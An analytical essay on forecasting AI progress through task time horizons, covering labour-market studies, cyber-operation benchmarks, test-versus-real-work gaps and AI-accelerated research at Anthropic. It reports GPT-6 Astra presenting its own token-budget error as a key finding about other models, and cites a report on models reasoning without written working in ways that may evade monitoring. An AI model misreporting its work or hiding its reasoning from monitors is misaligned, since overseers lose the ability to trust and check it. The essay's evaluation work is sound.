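METR pointed out that its benchmarks covered almost none of the key skills of managers and nurses, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. A much broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, April 2026), turned 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations into 12,078 concrete examples. It used only tasks that had a substantial written part and for which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.

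Five of the study's 41 models answered each example. People experienced in the work reported how long it takes and scored the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and 60% of answers scored at least 7.

The time humans need for a task only weakly predicted these scores. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. At that rate, an agent that succeeds on 60% of 1.5-hour tasks would succeed on about 53% of 15-hour tasks. On METR's curve from the earlier worked example, which has a slope of 0.8, the same increase in length would lower success from 60% to 19%.

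The next table shows how a curve this flat affects the horizon. The last column gives the factor by which the horizon grows when success on tasks of a fixed length rises from 60% to 70%. The first row uses the slope that Mertens and colleagues found when they refitted METR's data from 2025.

| Tasks | Rise in odds of failure when human time doubles | Growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | 38% | 2.6 times |
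| METR's cut-off for a meaningful horizon | 28% | 3.4 times |
| Personal care and service, the steepest job family | 12% | 14 times |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 9% | 33 times |
| All jobs in the study | 8% | 43 times |

None of the 22 job families had a slope near METR's cut-off. In 11 of them, including legal work and healthcare, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the families are small, but even the uncertainty range for the smallest did not reach the cut-off. METR designed its rule for individual models, while these slopes pool many models, but fitting the models separately did not make the curves systematically steeper.

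The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. With the pooled slope, this implies that their 50% horizon grew from about 48 hours to 2,000 hours, a full working year. But the 2,000-hour figure comes from extending a nearly flat line far beyond the data, since 99% of the tasks in the survey took five days or less. The models' 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes.

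The resulting doubling time is 2.7 months, shorter than METR's latest figure for software. Mertens and colleagues warn that a nearly flat curve can produce a very short doubling time with almost no additional automation. They prefer to track success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When they counted only answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time fell to 1.6 months, but the time needed to halve the failure rate rose from 2.2–2.8 years to 3.2–4.5 years.

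Computer and mathematical jobs had almost the same slope as management, so the study does not show that human time predicts success only in software. The difference from METR's results probably has more to do with the kind of task. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the model gave a single written answer of at most 700 words. That may have removed what makes long projects difficult, such as working through many files or remembering earlier decisions. The word limit is a less likely cause, because it should have hurt performance most on long tasks and made the curve steeper.

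Mertens and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the gap. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed the slope. Errors in the reported working times could flatten a curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The researchers think a more likely explanation is that METR's tasks usually have one correct result, while much office work has many acceptable ones.

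An undefined horizon is a more serious problem for early warning than a low one. An analyst can estimate the delay from a low horizon and a known growth rate. But managing an organisation or preparing a legal case has no usable horizon, so further doublings in software cannot be used to predict when AI will be able to do it. An official who wanted to follow such work would have to track success rates on the work itself.

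Those rates suggest a gradual change. Newer models were better by a similar amount on short and long tasks, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a rising tide. If the pace continued, models would complete 88 to 97% of the tasks to a minimally acceptable standard by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because limits on computing could slow progress. Software horizons could therefore rise rapidly while success rates across much of the economy rise by only a few percentage points a year, and it would be a false alarm to take the software trend as a sign of a jump in all kinds of work.

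### Models that answer without written reasoning

Some horizons are well defined but grow slowly. The June 2026 study of models that answer without writing out their reasoning, discussed earlier, found a three-minute horizon that doubled about once a year. At that rate, such models would take more than nine years to reach the horizon that METR's agents had in spring 2026.

A later result suggests that the pace may have changed. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out its working, maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested had reached only about six minutes. That increase is 2.7 doublings, which would take nearly three years at the June rate. The comparison is loose because the newer test covers only mathematics, but it shows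 why a slow trend in one kind of ability is weak grounds for expecting a long delay.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations matter most directly for national advantage, and three groups have measured AI task horizons in them. AISI, a UK government body, has published two estimates of their growth.

| Estimate | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | 6 minutes | about 5 months |
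| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | about 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

The earliest estimate is in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks that take experts between half a second and 25 hours. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters later acknowledged clear limitations, including that the models had only one attempt at each task.

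The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus's three-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. A rise from Peters's six minutes to three hours in about eight months would mean a doubling every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. The gap probably reflects different tasks and test conditions, so the growth rate within each study is more informative than a comparison of their time horizons.

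The level also depends heavily on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may process. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. At Lyptus's doubling time, an increase of that size would take ten months.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's November estimate implied that the task horizon for cyber tasks was growing about 2.8 times a year, while its February estimate implied 5.9 times. Leaving out any single model kept the February doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether those results were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

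The tests were also too easy for those two models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. Experts had timed just over a third of the tasks in the suite and only a few of the six longest.

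A warning based on software tasks works best for cyber. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months AISI found for cyber tasks. The skills overlap, and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks. A sustained acceleration in software is therefore good reason to expect one in cyber, though software results alone would not have shown how far the spring models exceeded AISI's cyber trend.

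AISI has since relied more on simulated networks, which are closer to a whole operation than AISI's separate tasks are. It estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of these networks, The Last Ones. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three.

AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the hardest of these in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. That is a striking gain between generations, but results on one network can't show how much longer the models' horizons became, because a modest gain in ability can turn consistent failure on one task into consistent success.

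The conditions also favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the simulated network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict the public version. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do alone against an unmonitored network with security controls, but much weaker evidence of what it can do against one with an active security team.

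Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are months behind the leading cyber models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best ones were four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. At AISI's February growth rate, the newer gap is about one to one and a half doublings. Defenders therefore have little time between the first appearance of an ability and its wide availability, even if they notice it immediately.

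### Biology, military planning and physical work

None of these studies gives a horizon for laboratory biology or military planning. METR's science questions are all ones a person can answer on paper, and the life-science tasks that Mertens and colleagues used also ended in a written answer. The slope for those life-science tasks was slightly flatter than the slope for all jobs together. In 2025, METR listed a benchmark on biological laboratory procedures among possible future experiments.

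AISI found that models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help people without expertise succeed at laboratory work, according to the news site DIGIT. These findings are important evidence about danger, but they measure how much a model helps a person rather than how long a task an agent can complete alone. A biological capability could therefore become dangerous without any unusual change in the horizon chart.

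Military planning would be especially hard to measure this way. Evaluators could time officers as they write plans, but no program can reliably score a plan for a war that has not happened. If experts scored the plans instead, AI success might depend only weakly on how long the task takes a human, as it did in the labour-market study. Software results can't show whether AI has a short horizon for such planning or no definable horizon.

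Self-driving is the only physical domain in METR's comparison. At one doubling every 20 months, the time between failures grows about 3.5-fold in three years. A software horizon that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in the same period. Driving may be a poor guide to factory robots or drones, but its slower progress is a reason not to assume that physical machines will follow the software trend.

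## Does success on tests carry over to real work?

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, need little background knowledge and produce results a program can score. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most AI benchmarks share these features and that much human work does not. A researcher whose training run goes wrong may have to find out what colleagues changed last week, decide how good a fix has to be, and work without a test to confirm that the fix is good enough.

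Horizons are therefore probably shorter on real work than on tests. As with computer use, a constant proportional gap would only delay the forecast, by about a year if real horizons were always a tenth as long. But if the gap keeps widening, no fixed correction will work.

METR's first paper has some evidence that the gap is constant. METR rated its tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as mistakes that can't be undone and surroundings that change while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rose about as fast on those as on the cleaner ones. However, no task had more than half of the features, so the range of messiness was narrow.

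The same paper shows how much background knowledge affects how long a task takes a person. When hired programmers fixed problems in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes can therefore count as a task of one to three hours, though an agent that completes it saves the maintainer only ten minutes.

### Code that passes its tests

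In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents. The agents used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and were attempting tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug fixes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Some changes broke other code or did not fully solve the problem, and others were too poorly written to keep.

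Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and the estimate of one half is already adjusted for this. The agents had just one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

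A second requirement of this kind can leave an agent with no horizon at all, not just a shorter one. Suppose maintainers reject half of all passing changes, whatever the length of the task. Even an agent that passed every test would then get only half of its work accepted. An agent that failed some tests at every task length would always get less than half accepted, so it would have no 50% horizon for accepted work until the rejection rate fell.

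Real software jobs can also lack a usable horizon for reasons nobody has explained. METR cites SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly track working time, so one would expect models to fail more often on expensive jobs.

### Work that calls for judgment

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included a few tasks that call for judgment about research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

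Models are getting better at this work. A year earlier, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a growth rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that METR has only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

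Epoch AI has tried a more direct test by giving models its own staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October, covering regular tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

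A score of 65% still meant that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if the rest of it was done well.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

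Rubric scores can be a poor guide to how close a task is to automation. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per requirement it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 82% of the time. Most of the increase in what an employer can hand over therefore comes after the model already meets most of the requirements. In real work the requirements are not independent, but a modest improvement can still take a task from needing constant correction to needing little.

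That change has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks, chart-making. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped the task from the trial and now partly automates it. Because Epoch drops tasks that AI can already do well enough, the average for the remaining ones understates overall progress.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how well coding agents do the work the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

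| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. OpenAI's September report explains that an AI agent judges whether each task succeeded. The task length is an estimate of how long the work would take a person, since no one times a person doing the same task. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

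The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 30 of every 100 tasks were unclear and 46% of the others succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Agents succeed far more often when a person steps in. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so counting those successes would more than double the unassisted rate. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days, even though agents working alone still failed most half-day tasks.

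Agents that rarely succeed unassisted can still be useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. In a hypothetical choice, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

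The rise from 23% to 46% could reflect better agents, better choices about what to delegate, or both. According to OpenAI's figures for August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers shifted 40% of all their requests from writing this code to monitoring training runs, the overall success rate would rise by almost 22 percentage points with no improvement in the agents.

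Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. As they come to trust agents, they may hand over harder problems that they would once have kept for themselves. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks during 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March.

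### Naam's comparison

The author and investor Ramez Naam argues that figures like OpenAI's discredit forecasts based on tests. He converted the Epoch index scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into 80% horizons and found them 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons inside the companies. Faisal gives Naam's internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the ratios imply test horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours.

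OpenAI's two success rates for October allow a rough check. If we treat the tasks in each band as having the length at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for one band and 5.7 hours for the other, a logistic curve like METR's through the two points gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted figure.

The 50% horizon is much more reliable than the 80% one. If agents had succeeded on 32% or 38% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would still be between 2.0 and 2.3 hours, but the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 6 to 28 minutes. Neither of OpenAI's success rates is close to 80%, so estimating the 80% horizon requires extending the curve far beyond them.

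Naam takes the Google figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's published description of the model. The figure is similar to OpenAI's, which suggests that the gap is not just a quirk of one company's classifier.

The gap does not depend on Naam's conversion from the Epoch index. That conversion is rough, and critics have objected to using an index that was never meant to measure human time. But METR measured the 80% horizon of the early Claude Mythos Preview directly and got 3.1 hours, almost 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, even though Mythos Preview came out half a year before the OpenAI data. The lower end of METR's interval, 1.6 hours, is still six times as long as OpenAI's figure.

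The conversion is a bigger problem for Naam's largest ratios. Naam compares the internal figures with an estimated 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. But if Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours had grown at METR's latest rate, the best model would have reached only about eight hours by September, so the ratios may be about three times too high.

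A second objection is that Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, comparing the best model from any company with the agents that OpenAI and Google use would count a difference between companies as a difference between tests and work. This too affects the ratios of 133 and 177 more than those of 33 and 41, which use each company's own models.

Anthropic has not published comparable figures that could settle whether success on tests carries over to real work. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Such a steep rise is evidence that real work is changing rapidly, but it can't be converted into the length of task Claude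 can complete unassisted.

The third objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as an experiment that needs missing data or a bug fix for a fault that lies elsewhere. METR's tasks are rarely impossible, because METR checks and repairs them. If a fifth of real tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 80% of real tasks.

The next table recalculates the 80% horizon from OpenAI's October figures, counting only the tasks that are possible.

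| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 77 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The two sets of human times may also measure different things. METR times people who are new to the project, and on its own code it found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew it. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take METR's newcomers between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Most of Naam's gap would then come from whose time is measured, and would be weak evidence about the agents' ability. An employer would still care about the insider's time, since that is the labour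 the agent replaces.

So the gap is real, and Newsroom America notes that OpenAI itself reports worse performance on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. But figures of 33 or 41 make the gap's size look far more certain than it is. Naam's evidence is strong against treating a test horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over unsupervised, but weaker against forecasts that use only the growth rate.

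### Is the gap constant or widening?

Naam says the gap has roughly tripled since June. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a separate estimate with the same kind of curve as before. METR's latest doubling time implies that test horizons grew 3.9-fold over those seven months.

| Horizon inside OpenAI | March | October | Growth | Doubling time | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
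| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | 5 months | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months | 3 times |

The 80% row agrees with Naam, but it is very weak evidence. If March's 13% success rate on the longer tasks were up to two points higher or lower, that month's 80% horizon could be from 6 to 22 minutes, so real 80% horizons could have grown faster than METR's trend or not at all.

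At 50% success, the gap seems to have widened more slowly. The horizon for work inside OpenAI had a doubling time of five months, which is only a little longer than METR's estimate of 4.3 months for test horizons since 2023 and shorter than the seven months of the original trend.

Other evidence suggests that the gap between test results and real work is widening somewhat. In the maintainer study, test scores rose about ten percentage points a year faster than the share of changes that maintainers would accept, though METR considered this result only suggestive. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

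However, METR found similar growth on messier and cleaner tasks in its first paper, and researchers may now be giving agents harder work than they did in March. If so, real ability has grown faster than OpenAI's success rates show, and the gap at 50% could be constant. If researchers have instead learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, the gap is widening faster than the table suggests. A slowly widening gap seems most likely, but seven months of estimates from one company is weak evidence.

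How much this matters depends on how reliable the forecast requires agents to be. The 50% horizon inside OpenAI, starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026, would reach one month of work in August 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in May 2029 if it doubled every five. A government could plan around that nine-month difference, though it would be awkward. The 80% horizon would reach one month in mid-2029 at the faster rate, but would take more than 14 years if it doubles only every 19 months. The test trend therefore gives very little guidance about when agents could do long, important work without supervision.

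OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation by saving a sample of researchers' tasks and giving the same ones to each new model. Experienced people would have to judge the results, and for some tasks, someone who knows the project would have to provide the time a person needs to complete them. Epoch's trial already does part of this. If Epoch kept solved tasks in the average and recorded how long its staff take on each task, it could track a horizon for real work alongside the one for tests.

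## How could longer horizons lead to a sudden jump?

The usual answer is that AI agents speed up the research that produces better AI agents. An agent with a time horizon of an hour can write the script for an experiment. One with a horizon of a week might run a series of experiments and report which ideas worked. Each researcher then gets more done, so an AI company finds improvements sooner and trains a better agent, which takes over still longer tasks.

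*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Research effort also depends on computing power for experiments.

Even if AI agents speed up research, each new generation could take longer to develop than the last. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research, and the first took 12 months to develop. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next arrives after 9 months and the one after that in just under 7. In theory, an endless series of generations would fit into four years. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the gaps grow to 15 months and then almost 19. Research speeds up in both cases, so an early speed-up does not show whether a jump will follow.

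### Horizons in forecasting models

In *AI 2027*, the feedback loop takes off once AI can do all of a company's coding, and AI far beyond human ability follows within the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that to about 75%. Because the scenario's takeoff begins when AI gains a particular ability, dating it from the horizon trend also requires estimating the horizon that corresponds to that ability.

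The same group's AI Futures Model forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months.

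The next table shows how much the required horizon matters. It starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026. The last column assumes the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| 1 year | May 2029 | May 2028 |
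| 3 years | late 2029 | July 2028 |
| Infinite | never | August 2029 |

If the doubling time stays constant, lowering the required horizon from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the same change brings it forward by only two months, but a one-year horizon arrives a year earlier than it would with constant doubling. The date can therefore depend more on whether doublings speed up than on which horizon is required.

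Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

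The starting value is a weakness of this method too. An earlier METR trial found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because some developers who expected AI to help them had declined to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to 2027.

In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a model that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It has eight parameters, and its threshold is the automation of 99% of AI research and development, which, according to METR, it predicts for about 2032. The last few percentage points matter because, if the work left to people were the only limit, research could go ten times as fast at 90% automation and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

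### Must horizons grow faster than exponentially?

If an AI ever becomes able to do any task a skilled person can, however long, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially, with doubling times getting shorter. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no task length at which it failed half the time. A horizon that doubles at a fixed rate is still finite on every date.

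One objection is that people also fail more often on longer tasks. The people METR timed had a finite horizon, so an AI that only matched human performance could have one too. The argument also doesn't establish when a jump would happen. Horizons could keep doubling at a steady rate until shortly before it, or slow down first, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts.

Even if the curve did steepen, ability might still grow at its usual pace, because longer projects may be barely harder for AI than shorter ones. The argument is sound for an AI with no limit on task length, but it supports predicting a jump only if research also gets faster.

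### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on research speed comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

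The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks, is similar at 2 times the earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

The estimate depends on the models and methods used. Alternative analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz argues that unreleased internal models rule out a single step up at Mythos, though the public models alone could be read that way.

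METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI was not yet contributing highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Most of the gain so far therefore seems to come from agents that help researchers rather than replace them.

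Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic's heavy redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it. The doubling is easier to evaluate than its cause because METR published the benchmark analysis behind the doubling.

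There are at least two other explanations. nostalgebraist suspects a late gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

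If the two inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale. AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration, since 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. This argument is based on incentives and does not establish how Anthropic divided its computing power.

METR's assessment greatly changed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as in *AI 2027* and was five months ahead of that scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such rapid progress by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That threshold is roughly when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without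 AI.

The simple extrapolations in the November update extend the recent pace of progress, the speed-ups that staff report and the share of Anthropic's research that AI does. None uses a time horizon, and most give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they all rely heavily on data from Anthropic. The group also kept only the simulated histories from its full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, and their median date was February 2027. Those runs were very unlikely under the model, and the forecasters reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

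### From a doubled pace to researchers' labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and compute multipliers, which are improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Total growth is therefore s + c, where s is the growth rate from better algorithms and c is the growth rate from more training compute. If c stays the same, doubling total growth means raising s to 2s + c. When the two sources contribute equally, s has to triple, and when algorithms contribute two-thirds of growth, s has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the increase in s to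 allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The next step is from algorithms to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies powers of the inputs:

research speed = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

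Cotra then accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate. Cotra guesses that, after several months at that rate, the labour speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models. A tenfold speed-up is like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day, which is more valuable than hiring ten times as many people.

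The answer changes considerably with the assumptions. The table does not account for new ideas becoming harder to find, and the last row assumes that algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress.

| Change to the calculation | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4 to 9 times |
| Tadepalli's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 | 3.5 to 7.4 times |
| Experiment compute grew as fast as labour | 2 to 3 times |
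| Overall pace rose 1.4 times, not 2 | about 3 times |

A tenfold speed-up would be far larger than estimates made only months earlier. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic before Mythos was announced. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up of all work very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

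METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested productivity directly instead of relying on what staff say about their own. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training, run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

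The 1.8-fold speedup is relative to Opus 4.6, so it does not measure the total benefit of using AI. If Opus 4.6 already made researchers 1.6 times as fast as they would be without AI, as the spring estimate suggests, Fable 5 would make them about 2.9 times as fast. That is below Cotra's range, but Anthropic's staff also use stronger internal models. The trial was a pilot with one task, which had a clear numerical target, and agents do best on that kind of work. The trial is good evidence that newer models save researchers substantial time on such work, but weak evidence about research as a whole.

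### What could slow the loop?

The computing power available for experiments could limit how much research speeds up. If half of research time were spent waiting for experiments that could not run any faster, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of research. Cotra's estimate for algorithmic progress, two to three times the old rate, is already at or above that limit. Davidson concludes that the evidence rules out the strongest claims about a computing bottleneck, but that a bottleneck could still appear later. Tadepalli's explanation would weaken even this conclusion, because if more experiment compute contributed to the speed-up, we cannot tell from it how much labour alone could speed up research.

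Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales. If so, agents could not discover the next improvements until the company built larger computing clusters. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so others cannot judge how carefully METR considered scale.

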